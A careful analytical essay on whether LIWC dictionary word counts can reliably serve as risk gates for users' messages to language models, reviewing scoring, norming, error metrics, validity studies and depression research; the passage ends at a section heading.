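# Can dictionary-based psychological word counts serve as trustworthy risk gates for language models?

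## How a word count becomes a risk gate

A dictionary-based measure is a score that a computer calculates by counting the words in a text that appear on a fixed list. Psychologists compile each list to represent a psychological or grammatical category, such as sadness, anger or first-person pronouns, and treat a high count as a clue to the writer's state of mind. The most widely used program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which the social psychologist James Pennebaker and his student Martha Francis first wrote in the early 1990s. Researchers have used it in thousands of published articles, on subjects from political speeches to mental health.

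Some people now propose to use such scores inside conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Software would score each message and, if the score exceeded some threshold, block the message, send it to a different model, alert a human, or change the reply. This kind of rule is called a risk gate. Its main attraction is that a person can see which words produced the score and why the gate was triggered, which isn't possible with a neural network's judgement. But a transparent rule can still pick out the wrong people, so whether the gate deserves trust depends mostly on how well the word counts measure what they are supposed to measure.

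### Where the word lists came from

LIWC began as a way to avoid rating essays by hand. In the 1980s Pennebaker and colleagues found that people who wrote about emotional upheavals were physically healthier afterwards. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, recall that these studies produced hundreds of writing samples, and that how people told their stories seemed bound to be related to whose health improved. The researchers asked judges to read the essays and rate them on many dimensions, but the task was too complex and the ratings were unreliable and subjective. So Pennebaker and Francis wrote a simple program that counted a small group of emotion words, and then added more categories.

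In *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)*, the manual for the program's second version, Pennebaker and Francis (1999) report that the people who benefited most from writing tended to use many positive emotion words and a moderate number of negative ones. Their use of "cognitive" words, those used in thinking things through, rose from the first day of writing to the last.

That finding is about averages over groups of people who each wrote several essays for a study. A risk gate has to make a decision about one writer, usually from less than a paragraph of text.

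The text is also messier. Pennebaker and Francis tell users to clean each file before running the program, because misspellings, colloquialisms, foreign words and abbreviations are usually missing from the dictionaries. If a typist removes the periods from "U.S.", the program counts "US" as a first-person plural pronoun. They also tell transcribers to run filler phrases such as "I mean" and "you know" together so that the program doesn't count the pronouns. The current version, LIWC-22, includes emoticons as well as words in its lists, but nobody proofreads chat messages before a gate scores them.

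### From words to a category score

LIWC-22 comes with more than 100 built-in dictionaries. The one for cognitive processes has over 1,000 entries and the one for affiliation, the need to connect with others, has over 350. Scoring takes three steps. The program splits the text into words. It compares each word with the entries in every dictionary, where an entry can be a whole word or a stem followed by an asterisk, which matches any ending. (Pennebaker and Francis warn that "plum*" will match "plumbing" and "plump" as well as "plums".) Then it divides the number of matches by the number of words:

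Category score = 100 × matches ÷ total words

For example, the message "I feel sad and my friends never call me" has nine words. Three of them, "I", "my" and "me", are first-person singular pronouns, so the message's I-usage is 100 × 3 ÷ 9, or 33.3%. One word, "sad", is on the sadness list, so its sadness score is 100 × 1 ÷ 9, or 11.1%.

A word can count towards several categories at once. "Celebrate" is in the dictionaries for both positive emotion and achievement. Some categories are also nested, so every anger word is also a negative emotion word and an emotion word, and "sad" likewise counts towards broader categories. A gate that adds several of these scores together may therefore treat one word as several pieces of evidence.

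The 1999 manual gives I-usage for some sample texts: 1.6% for Lincoln's first inaugural address, 7% for a segment of Howard Stern's radio show, 13.5% for a poem by Anne Sexton, and zero for a poem by Sylvia Plath. Both poets died by suicide, yet their poems are at opposite ends of this range, so the pronouns in one short text can't reliably predict a writer's fate. At 33.3%, the nine-word message scores more than twice as high as Sexton's poem, mainly because it is so short. If the same message were written in six words, as "I feel sad, friends never call", I-usage would fall by half, to 16.7%, and the sadness score would rise by half, also to 16.7%.

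The program's developers know about this problem. In LIWC's *How It Works*, they call the program "a relatively crude instrument" and advise some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words. They expect far more reliable results from 10,000 words than from 100. Their example of an error is "mad", which is on the anger list but can also express infatuation ("he's mad for her"). They argue that someone who is actually happy will tend to use other positive words and few other angry ones, so the total will still be right. That is reasonable for an essay, but a nine-word message has hardly any other words to correct the mistake.

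A gate could avoid this problem by pooling a user's messages until it has enough words, but it would then react more slowly. In a 500-word conversation, a single "sad" adds 0.2 percentage points to the sadness score, so the pooled score will barely change if someone's mood collapses in the latest message.

Most LIWC outputs are percentages that anyone with the dictionary could recompute. But four summary measures (analytical thinking, clout, authenticity and emotional tone) come from proprietary algorithms, and LIWC leaves them blank when a text is too short.

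### From a score to a decision

A percentage alone doesn't indicate whether anything is unusual, since people use first-person pronouns much more often than sadness words. The usual fix is a z-score, which gives the distance between a score and the average of some comparison group, in units of that group's standard deviation (its typical spread):

z = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

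The comparison group serves as the norm. The gate then needs a threshold, such as "act if z is above 2", and a rule for what to do when a message's score exceeds it.

Even with the same message, dictionary and threshold, the choice of norm can determine whether the gate fires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I-usage in a collection of long essays has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The nine-word message then has a z-score of (33.3 − 5) ÷ 3, about 9.4, and the gate fires. If the norm instead comes from short chat messages, where percentages vary much more, the mean might be 12% and the standard deviation 12 points. The z-score is then (33.3 − 12) ÷ 12, about 1.8, and the gate does not fire. Auditors therefore need to see the norm as well as the word list.

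The gate's function also depends on where it sits in the conversation. Designers can use a score in at least three ways, and evidence for one use isn't evidence for the others.

- **Screening the user's messages.** The score is supposed to reveal something about the person, such as distress, and an alarm usually brings in a human or a different response. Senso, which sells monitoring and filtering software to schools, describes "safeguarding libraries" of language patterns that alert a school when a student may be in distress or isolated.
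- **Screening the model's replies.** Here the target is the text itself, and the system can hold back or rewrite a bad reply before the user sees it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a screen for signs of a one-sided emotional attachment between user and chatbot. It evaluates the user's prompt and the chatbot's response separately at each turn. The evaluator in that design is a language model that takes in the whole preceding dialogue, where a word count would see only the words in front of it.
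- **Feeding the scores to the model.** The software adds the numbers to the model's context, the text that the model works from, and the model adapts its reply. There may be no threshold at all.

The third use gives up part of the transparency that makes word counts attractive. A person can still check how the anxiety score was calculated, but can't directly see how the neural network uses it.

### Kreindler's proposal and its test

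The third use has the most explicit proposal behind it. *Using Psycholinguistic Signals to Improve AI Safety* (Jonathan Kreindler, September 2025) argues that safety work looks too much at models' outputs, such as toxic or false statements, and too little at what happens to the user during an exchange. Each message gives the model a chance to influence the user's confidence and judgement, and over time the user may come to depend on the model. Kreindler wants to measure these effects in the user's own words. In Kreindler's view, ordinary sentiment analysis misses the states that matter, such as cognitive overload, vulnerability or a growing appetite for risk.

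Software computes z-scores from the user's prompts on measures associated with states such as uncertainty, dependence and overload, then adds a short list of these scores to the model's context. Nobody has to retrain the model or tell it how to change its style. Researchers could also collect the scores over many conversations to help study how AI affects people's thinking and sense of agency.

Kreindler tested the idea on five simulated multi-turn customer-service conversations, each with a customer in a different psychological state. One customer was anxious, mentally overloaded and worried about a missing package; another was very frustrated. Five language models compared the appropriateness of the replies the model gave with and without access to the scores, using four scales from 0 to 10.

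| Average rating | Without scores | With scores | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 8.08 | 9.36 | 1.28 |
| Helpfulness | 7.52 | 9.36 | 1.84 |
| Reassurance | 7.32 | 9.28 | 1.96 |
| Responsiveness | 7.92 | 9.40 | 1.48 |

The replies with scores won every comparison. The anxious customer got more reassurance and clearer explanations. The model acknowledged the frustrated customer's complaint straight away and skipped unnecessary explanations.

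This is some evidence that adding the scores leads to replies that language models rate more highly, but weak evidence that the word counts were responsible. The scores summarize words in messages the model already had. The summary may have helped because it was accurate, or any prompt to consider the customer's mood might have worked as well. A third set of replies, written with shuffled scores or just the sentence "this customer may be anxious" in place of the real scores, would help distinguish these explanations. Using five judges adds little evidence because they all rated replies to the same five customers.

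The test is even less relevant to risk gates, because it had no real users and the most serious risk in it was a lost parcel. Kreindler also made the task easier by choosing each customer's state in advance and including no one who wrote calmly while desperate or dramatically while fine. The results therefore can't show how many people in trouble such a system would miss or how many others it would wrongly flag.

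I also doubt that the four scales measure safety. Kreindler argues that clearer replies reduce overload, reassurance builds trust and responsiveness prevents frustration. That may be right for a customer waiting for a package. But overreliance is one of the dangers the proposal is meant to address, and a model that gets better at reassuring anxious people could easily make it worse.

Kreindler calls the findings preliminary, points out that the dialogues are simulated and the judges are language models, and asks for larger evaluations by humans. The post recommends norming the scores to the setting in which they will be used, which matters here because the experiment's norms came from spoken conversation. Kreindler also warns that systems can misuse the scores, and recommends processing them briefly without storing them so that no one can build profiles of users. Kreindler was still exploring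 how to detect sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) and overreliance, and had no results to report.

Kreindler also discloses a commercial interest, having co-founded Receptiviti, which holds the exclusive commercial rights to LIWC, and says the post is meant to invite feedback, not to promote a product. Pennebaker also co-founded the company.

By 2026 the company had an arm for this work, Receptiviti Labs. Receptiviti describes it as building "measurement infrastructure" for AI systems that take the user's state into account, and advertises more than 200 psychological dimensions. The intended uses include tracking a conversation over time, making chatbots safer and adapting replies to the user's state. The research areas include cognitive load and how risk escalates over a long interaction. Receptiviti listed no public models or datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers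 share them. The company also points to more than 34,000 peer-reviewed citations, which show how widely researchers use the method but not how often a gate built on it would be wrong. The five recent papers it highlights range from how language models answer personality surveys to how people write around episodes of self-injury, and judging by the company's summaries, none of them tests a gate.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

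A trial of a gate would need to compare its alarms with an independent assessment of each person, such as a clinical interview. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate screens 100 people, 10 of whom are in serious distress.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate fires | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Gate stays quiet | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone screened, here 10 of 100 (10%). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the gate flags, here 7 of 10 (70%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the gate does not flag, here 72 of 90 (80%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 7 of 25 (28%).

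The gate has high sensitivity but low precision. It catches most of the people in distress, but nearly three in four of the people it flags are not in distress. Accuracy is even less informative, because the gate classifies 79 people out of 100 correctly, while a gate that never fired would classify 90 correctly and miss everyone in distress.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the designers lower it, the gate will usually catch more of the 10 true cases and wrongly flag more of the 90 non-cases. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that the true case scores higher in the equivalent of 675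 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC measures how well a score ranks people, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be false because it doesn't factor in the base rate.

Kreindler's experiment can't supply any of the entries in this table, though other research can supply some, at least for particular states and kinds of text.

### What a trustworthy gate would have to do

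The score first has to measure the state it is named after, a property psychologists call construct validity. Frequent use of "I" might indicate painful self-focus, or the person might just be telling a story about their weekend.

The gate's error rate also has to be low enough for the action it triggers. Eighteen false alarms for every seven real ones might be acceptable if an alarm adds a gentle question to the reply, but probably not if it leads to a call to a student's parents.

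Those error rates have to hold for each group of people who will use the system. A gate with an acceptable average error rate can still fail for a group whose members express distress in different words or write in another dialect or language.

Finally, the gate has to keep working when the wording changes, whether people are hiding something or just phrasing it differently. "Friends never call. Whatever." contains no first-person pronoun and no "sad", but the person who typed it may feel just as bad as the one who sent the nine-word message.

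## Studies of whether the categories measure what they name

The case for trusting a category score begins with how people chose the words in it. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, the manual by Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues for the 2007 version of the program, describes the process. For the emotion categories, the developers took candidate words from mood questionnaires, Roget's Thesaurus and English dictionaries, and groups of three to six judges brainstormed more. A word stayed on a list if at least two of three judges voted for it. In a second round, the judges sorted words into narrower categories, and their agreement ranged from 93% for insight words to 100% for categories such as death and religion. The developers later ran the lists over more than 8 million words of text and dropped categories that people rarely used or that performed badly.

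This is good evidence that the words seem to fit their categories when read on a list. But the judges in the second round worked from alphabetical lists, so they didn't see the words in sentences.

The developers also compared the scores with readers' impressions. In a 1996 experiment by Pennebaker and Francis, 72 students wrote on three consecutive days. About half wrote about their deepest feelings on coming to college, and the rest described an object or event unemotionally. Four judges rated the essays on dimensions that corresponded to LIWC categories. The last column of this table gives the correlation between the judges' ratings and the word counts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two alpha columns measure reliability. The numbers come from the 2007 manual.

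| Category | Entries on the list | Binary alpha | Raw alpha | Correlation with judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function words | 464 | 0.97 | 0.40 | none given |
| Articles | 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | none given |
| First-person singular | 12 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Family | 64 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Anxiety | 91 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 184 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Sadness | 101 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

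Pennebaker and colleagues call the scores and the ratings "highly correlated", which is fair for family words but not for sadness. The sample had only 72 writers, so the true correlation for sadness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The experiment gives no sign that the sadness count worked, though it doesn't prove the count was useless. The developers have revised the dictionaries several times since 1996, but the pattern is still awkward for a risk gate, because the program's scores matched the judges' ratings much better on topics and grammar than on the emotions a gate would need to detect.

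### Why function words score both 0.97 and 0.40

Both reliability figures are versions of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire's items all measure the same thing. Here each word on the list counts as an item. If people who use one anger word also tend to use the others, alpha is close to 1. The binary version scores each word 1 if it occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The raw version scores each word by the percentage of the text it makes up.

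Much of the gap comes from text length. A 3,000-word essay will probably contain "because", "several" and "without" at least once each, while a 50-word note may contain none of them. In the binary version these words seem to go together, even if the only difference between the writers is that one of them wrote more. A long list then magnifies the effect. If k is the number of words on the list, r is the average correlation between any two of them, and all the words vary equally, then

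alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 464 function words, an average correlation of just 0.065 gives an alpha of 0.97. An alpha of 0.40 needs only about 0.0014.

Percentages remove most of the effect of text length, but a few very common words then produce most of the variation in the total. "The" might make up 5% of a text, for example, while "whereas" hardly ever appears. As a result, alpha comes out low even if the rarer words do tend to appear in the same texts. People also tend to say something once and move on, so a writer who has just used "furious" has less need to use "annoyed". Pennebaker and colleagues therefore warn that the binary method can overestimate reliability and that the raw method tends to underestimate it.

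The raw figure is more relevant to a gate that compares category scores with a threshold, because a category score is a percentage. The binary figure would suit a gate that fires whenever any listed word appears, but that gate would fire more often on long messages, regardless of the writer's mood. The developers calculated both figures from 2,800 text files in their own research collection, so neither is an estimate for single chat messages.

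A word list's reliability doesn't establish its construct validity. The list of articles ("a", "an" and "the") has an alpha of only 0.14, but it's still a good list of articles. The sadness list has a binary alpha of 0.91 but almost no correlation with what the judges saw in the essays. LIWC's developers say in *Dictionary Workbench*, a help page for people who build their own lists, that a dictionary can be good with low internal consistency or bad with high internal consistency.

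### Words in the wrong sense

A more direct test is to read the counted words in their sentences. In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) drew 1,000 occurrences of LIWC emotion words, half from the positive list and half from the negative list, from 12.7 million Facebook posts. Three judges decided whether each sentence would convey less of the emotion without the word, and the study used the majority verdict.

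The judges accepted 67.9% of the positive words and 72.8% of the negative ones, or 70.4% overall. The test was lenient, since it counted "happy" in "Happy New Year" as positive emotion. It was also hard to apply consistently, with all three judges agreeing on 74% of the words, compared with the 34% that Schwartz and colleagues would expect by chance.

One annotator then looked for the cause of the error in 100 of the rejected cases. (The published counts add up to 104.)

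| Cause | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong sense of the word | 38 | "play" for running a video file |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "play" for a theatre performance |
| Negation | 16 | "don't be afraid to fail" |
| Wishing for the feeling | 6 | wishing everyone could be happy |
| Stem matches another word | 5 | "numb*" matches "number" |
| Other | 24 | sarcasm, memes, other languages |

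Negation causes fewer errors here than ambiguity, so a rule that ignores words after "not" would not fix most of the errors. There is no separate count of errors from sarcasm, but a word list cannot detect sarcasm and counts "great, just great" as two positive words.

Schwartz and colleagues tried to fix the lists by removing ambiguous words. For each word, they estimated the probability that it appears as its most common part of speech and the probability that it then has its most common meaning. They multiplied the two probabilities and squared the result, because both the list's intended meaning and the writer's meaning have to be the common one. A word that is a verb 80% of the time, and has its usual verb meaning in 90% of those cases, scores (0.8 × 0.9)², or about 0.52. Keeping only words that scored above 0.5 raised precision to 77.3%.

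But the stricter lists also kept only 471 of the 1,000 occurrences. About 704 of the original occurrences were correct, and about 364 of those remained, so the stricter lists lost nearly half of the correct ones. That loss is reasonable for a researcher with millions of posts, but it is more serious for a gate meant to detect distress, which could miss people who are in distress.

LIWC's accuracy also depends on the setting. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2009 test by Bantum and Owen on an online breast cancer support group, where LIWC caught 88% of the words that expressed emotion, but only 31% of the words it counted expressed the emotion it assigned to them. Annotators in the two studies followed different instructions, which may explain some of the difference from the Facebook results. Even so, a gate's designers can't assume that an error rate from one website will hold on another. These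 percentages also measure accuracy on words rather than on people, and a writer who is content may use a correctly counted "sad" to describe a film.

Errors of this kind can be large enough to create a finding. A 2010 study by Back, Küfner and Egloff used LIWC on messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001, and reported that anger rose steadily through the day. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found 16,624 anger words in the messages. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages sent to a single pager. The messages asked someone to reboot a computer and included the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counted as an anger word. By mid-afternoon a machine was sending them more than 500 times an hour.

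Without those messages, the correlation between time of day and anger words fell from 0.84 to 0.20. Messages sent after the first attack still contained more anger words on average than those sent before it, a sign of some reaction, but most of the steep rise came from one computer's messages. Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reports that the original researchers conceded their study was seriously flawed.

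Chatbot users often paste in text that they didn't write, including error logs. "Kill" is on LIWC2007's lists for both anger and death, and programmers regularly ask how to kill a process. A gate could exclude code and logs before counting, but someone has to anticipate each exception.

### Emotion words and felt emotion

Even if the word "sad" always expressed sadness, people might not use more emotion words when they feel more emotion. To test whether they do, researchers need a second measure of emotion, and they have usually asked people how they feel.

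In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied 185 students who wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, the students also reported how much positive and negative emotion they had felt during a particular hour. Research assistants transcribed the students' speech, and the researchers ran it through the 2015 version of LIWC. The main analysis used 1,579 reports, each matched with the student's recorded words from the surrounding three hours (177 on average).

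Students' LIWC scores for positive emotion, negative emotion, sadness, anxiety and anger did not change detectably when they felt better or worse than usual. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of about 0.12 (0 means no relationship), so it is unlikely to have missed a strong one. Ratings by people who listened to the recordings matched the students' own reports better, with an effect of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. The number of words a student spoke had an effect of 0.20 for positive emotion, which made it more informative about mood than any of the emotion lists.

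The observers had the advantage of hearing tone of voice, which transcripts leave out. Sun and colleagues limit their conclusion to everyday speech, much of which is about ordering food or arranging to meet.

Facebook posts allow a fairer comparison, because human readers and the program work from the same text. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies in which young adults recorded their feelings throughout the day. Their reported feelings and the emotion words in their posts did not predict each other. Simulations with increasing numbers of observations did produce statistically significant relationships, but in three of the six models these were in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. However, judges' ratings of the same posts' emotionality consistently predicted how the writers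 felt. The posts evidently contained information about the writers' feelings that the word counts did not capture.

Some studies do find a link between emotion words and emotion. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media*, a 2015 study of 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, reports statistically significant correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and a separate measure of emotion. Even a correlation of 0.2 means word use accounts for only about 4% of the variation in measured emotion between people.

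Sun and colleagues point out that an emotion-word score may still predict some outcome without measuring subjective feeling. A gate could use a "sadness" score to predict self-harm, for example, but its designers would need evidence that the score predicts self-harm and couldn't rely on the name of the category.

### Word lists against language models

If human readers outperform word counts, language models might too. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested three OpenAI models on nearly 48,000 tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages. People had already labelled the texts for properties such as sentiment, emotion and offensiveness. The models received no extra training, only short instructions, such as to rate the amount of an emotion in a headline from 1 to 7.

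Rathje and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of sentiment and four emotions in 213 headlines with human ratings and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.77. They also scored the headlines with LIWC and another dictionary, adding a rule to handle negation. They argue that dictionaries are often less accurate than newer methods, partly because dictionaries count words without considering the rest of the sentence.

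The newer GPT models were worse at classifying sentiment in English tweets. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) fell from 0.685 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.633 for GPT-4 and 0.615 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 was more likely than its predecessor to find sentiment in tweets that people considered neutral, and the same tendency would cause false alarms in a gate. These models date from early 2024 or before, and later ones are probably better at interpreting text overall, but this result is a reason to test each new model separately.

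This test also differs from the ones on felt emotion, because a headline can be sad without revealing how the journalist felt. Rathje and colleagues show that language models can approximate human judgements of a text, and Kross and colleagues show that human judgements of a post can track its writer's feelings. It's therefore reasonable to expect that a model could track feelings better than a word count, but confirming this would require testing both on the same writers.

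### What LIWC-22 counts and misses

The current version of LIWC, LIWC-22, should be judged separately because its developers revised the emotion categories. It separates words that name emotions from words that are merely positive or negative in tone. There is some reason to expect this to help. Sun and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cohen, who removed words with common unemotional meanings, such as "pretty" and "like", from the 2007 lists and got scores more strongly linked to distress and depression.

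Hunter and Grant (2025) checked LIWC-22 by hand in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets ...* and answered the title's question "No." They corrected the spelling in posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum, as the manual requires, and examined how the program classified words in 15 categories. They counted a false positive when the program misclassified a word, and a miss when it left out a word that clearly belonged in the category, judging by the word's dictionary definition and synonyms.

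| Category | Words counted | Correct | Missed | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal pronouns | 231 | 230 | 0 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 280 | 139 | 1 | 49.6% | 99.3% |
| Positive emotion | 22 | 22 | 14 | 100% | 61.1% |
| Negative emotion | 32 | 31 | 22 | 96.9% | 58.5% |
| Anger | 10 | 10 | 14 | 100% | 41.7% |

When LIWC-22 counted a word as an emotion word, it was nearly always correct, a much better result than on Facebook in 2013. Its narrower lists may partly explain the improvement, although the texts and the definition of an error also differed. Its weakness was that it missed emotion words, including 14 of 24 anger words.

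The study covers 2,771 words from a collection of 417 million. With only 24 anger words in the sample, the true recall for anger could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, and the range is probably wider because the words came from so few people. The number of misses also depends on Hunter and Grant's judgement of which words belong in the category. They defend the small sample as a search for counterexamples, and it is enough to show that LIWC-22 can miss a lot of emotional language, but not how much the program would miss in conversations with a chatbot, where people write about different things and in different ways.

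Some of the misses had simple causes. The broad category for feelings includes "regret" and "guilt" but not "sorry". The dictionary misspells a racial slur, so the program misses the slur when it is spelled correctly. And if LIWC-22 matches a phrase such as "you mean" in one category, it apparently can't count "you" in another. Hunter and Grant could find these faults because LIWC-22 lets users see its word lists and highlights the matches in the text, which is an advantage of a readable method. The developers could correct a spelling in minutes, but they would find it much harder to list every way that people express anger.

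### Do the errors average out?

The developers' main reply, as with "mad", is that mistakes matter less as the amount of text grows. They also argue, in a passage that Hunter and Grant quote, that words carry "psychological information over and above their literal meaning". On this view, some counts can be wrong as long as the totals differ between people in a meaningful way.

That is a good reply for many research questions. Suppose that 30% of emotion-word matches are wrong in every group. A group with twice as many matches as another will still have about twice as many correct ones. The same reasoning supports work on whole populations, such as a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2022) that compares emotion measures from social media with surveys in the UK and Austria.

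But averaging only removes errors that fall in both directions. The pager data contained 280,074 text messages, and the error grew through the day because one machine kept repeating it. A programmer who constantly writes about killing processes will still have a high anger score after a thousand messages. In Sun and colleagues' study, emotion scores had no significant relationship with students' average reported emotions, even when the analysis compared 248 students using about 2,500 words from each. That analysis could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.2, but it gives little support to the idea that more words would reveal a signal.

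If a chat message contains one emotion word and the Facebook precision applies, there is about a 30% chance that the word doesn't express the emotion. LIWC-22's narrower lists may reduce that risk, but they leave out some words that do express emotion. If Hunter and Grant's recall for anger is accurate, the program would miss 58% of messages that express anger in just one word. If a message contained three such words and each had an independent chance of a match, the program would catch at least one about 80% of the time (1 − 0.583³). It would therefore probably detect anger in a long rant but miss it in a curt message from someone equally angry. These estimates don't include the sampling noise that affects any percentage from a short text.

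The developers' defence is strongest for function words. "I" nearly always means the writer, whatever the topic, and people use it often enough that many short messages contain it. Hunter and Grant found only one error in 231 personal pronouns. A gate based on the use of "I" would therefore avoid most of the problems with ambiguous words and incomplete lists.

Even when a dictionary counts pronouns accurately, linking a high score to a state of mind requires independent evidence. Researchers have looked for that link most persistently in depression.

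## Depression: pooled correlations and experiments

*Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) traces the interest in depressed people's word use to two theories. In 1987 Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg proposed that people who lose an important source of self-esteem, such as a partner, focus on themselves to deal with the loss, and that depressed people stay stuck in this self-focus, so they should say "I" more often. Aaron Beck had argued in 1967 that depressed people see themselves, others and the future negatively, which should lead them to use more negative emotion words and fewer positive ones. In 2004 Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker found all three patterns when they compared essays about starting college by 31 depressed students and 67 others.

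Researchers have since looked for the same patterns in diaries, therapy sessions and social media posts, with mixed results. Several have therefore turned to meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate and can distinguish a weak pattern from chance.

### The pooled correlations

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns (I-usage), from 3,758 people in total. The pooled correlation was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.16. The meta-analysis included many unpublished results because journals tend to prefer positive findings, but the unpublished correlations were not detectably weaker than the published ones. The correlation also did not detectably differ by gender. The link is very unlikely to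 be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.13 means that depression accounts for less than 2% of the variation in I-usage.

Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories in the United States and Germany, and registered their analysis in advance. They found a correlation of 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) between depression and I-usage. Edwards and Holtzman were among the co-authors, so this estimate isn't fully independent of theirs. The link held for "I" and "me" but not for possessives such as "my", which LIWC also counts towards I-usage. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.12, in people's messages to the chatbot.

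Tølbøll's meta-analysis gives figures that look much larger. Some of the studies it covers compare word use in depressed and healthy groups and report Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Others correlate word use with symptom severity. The third column below shows d converted to a correlation, assuming groups of equal size, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

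| Words | Depressed vs healthy (d) | d as a correlation | Correlation with severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person singular | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.21 | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) |
| Negative emotion | 0.72 (0.32 to 1.13) | 0.34 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |
| Positive emotion | −0.38 (−0.72 to −0.05) | −0.19 | −0.21 (−0.34 to −0.08) |

For pronouns and positive emotion words, most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of study comes from their different units. Only negative emotion words have a much stronger link to depression in the group comparisons, and that estimate is the least trustworthy of the three. It comes from six studies, and the smaller ones reported larger effects, which suggests that small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. The analysis appeared in a student linguistics journal, and none of its group comparisons includes more than ten studies.

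### Why patients and healthy controls look so different

Comparisons between patients and healthy people do tend to exaggerate how well a word count would work in a mixed population. One reason is that researchers usually recruit similar numbers of each. If p is the share of depressed people in the sample, then

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (p × (1 − p)))

With equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, a d of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. If only 10% of the people are depressed, the same difference in the use of "I" corresponds to a correlation of 0.13, because most of the variation is among people who aren't depressed.

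The other reason is that these comparisons leave out people with intermediate symptoms. Suppose the correlation between symptoms and I-usage is 0.13 in the general population, and a study's patients score three standard deviations higher on symptoms than its controls. If the relationship is linear, the groups should differ in I-usage by about 0.13 × 3, or 0.39 standard deviations. Two people chosen at random differ in symptoms by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so the expected difference in their I-usage is about 0.15. Tølbøll similarly points out that someone who scores 13 on a depression questionnaire will hardly write differently from someone who scores 12.

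*Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared depressed and healthy people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, and found that the depressed participants used more anxiety words and more words with a negative tone. Those differences may be real but of little use for identifying depression among chatbot users, because a gate usually has to deal with a mixed population, including many people who are stressed, grieving or mildly unwell.

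### Depression or general distress?

Tackman and colleagues also measured negative emotionality, a person's general tendency to feel bad, and found that it had much the same relationship with I-usage as depression did. When they controlled for the other trait, the link with depression shrank substantially, but the link with negative emotionality did not. They conclude that frequent use of "I" is better understood as a sign of proneness to distress than as a specific sign of depression.

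Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, tested specificity across more conditions. They collected a year of tweets from 1,006 people who had filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They trained a model to predict depression from the LIWC scores of 70% of the users and tested it on the other 30%.

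The model's predictions correlated at 0.16 with actual depression scores and explained 2.5% of the variance. Although the model was trained only on depression, its predictions also correlated at 0.21 with generalised anxiety, 0.19 with schizotypy (traits that resemble mild psychotic symptoms) and 0.16 with social anxiety. The test group had only about 300 people, so the differences between these correlations could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the model detected depression better than anxiety. When Kelley and colleagues removed the overlap between conditions, I-usage was most closely associated with compulsivity and intrusive thoughts.

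A gate that adds a kind word to the reply doesn't need to distinguish anxiety from depression. But the word count isn't enough evidence for a gate to flag "possible depression" to a clinician.

### The same people, eight kinds of text

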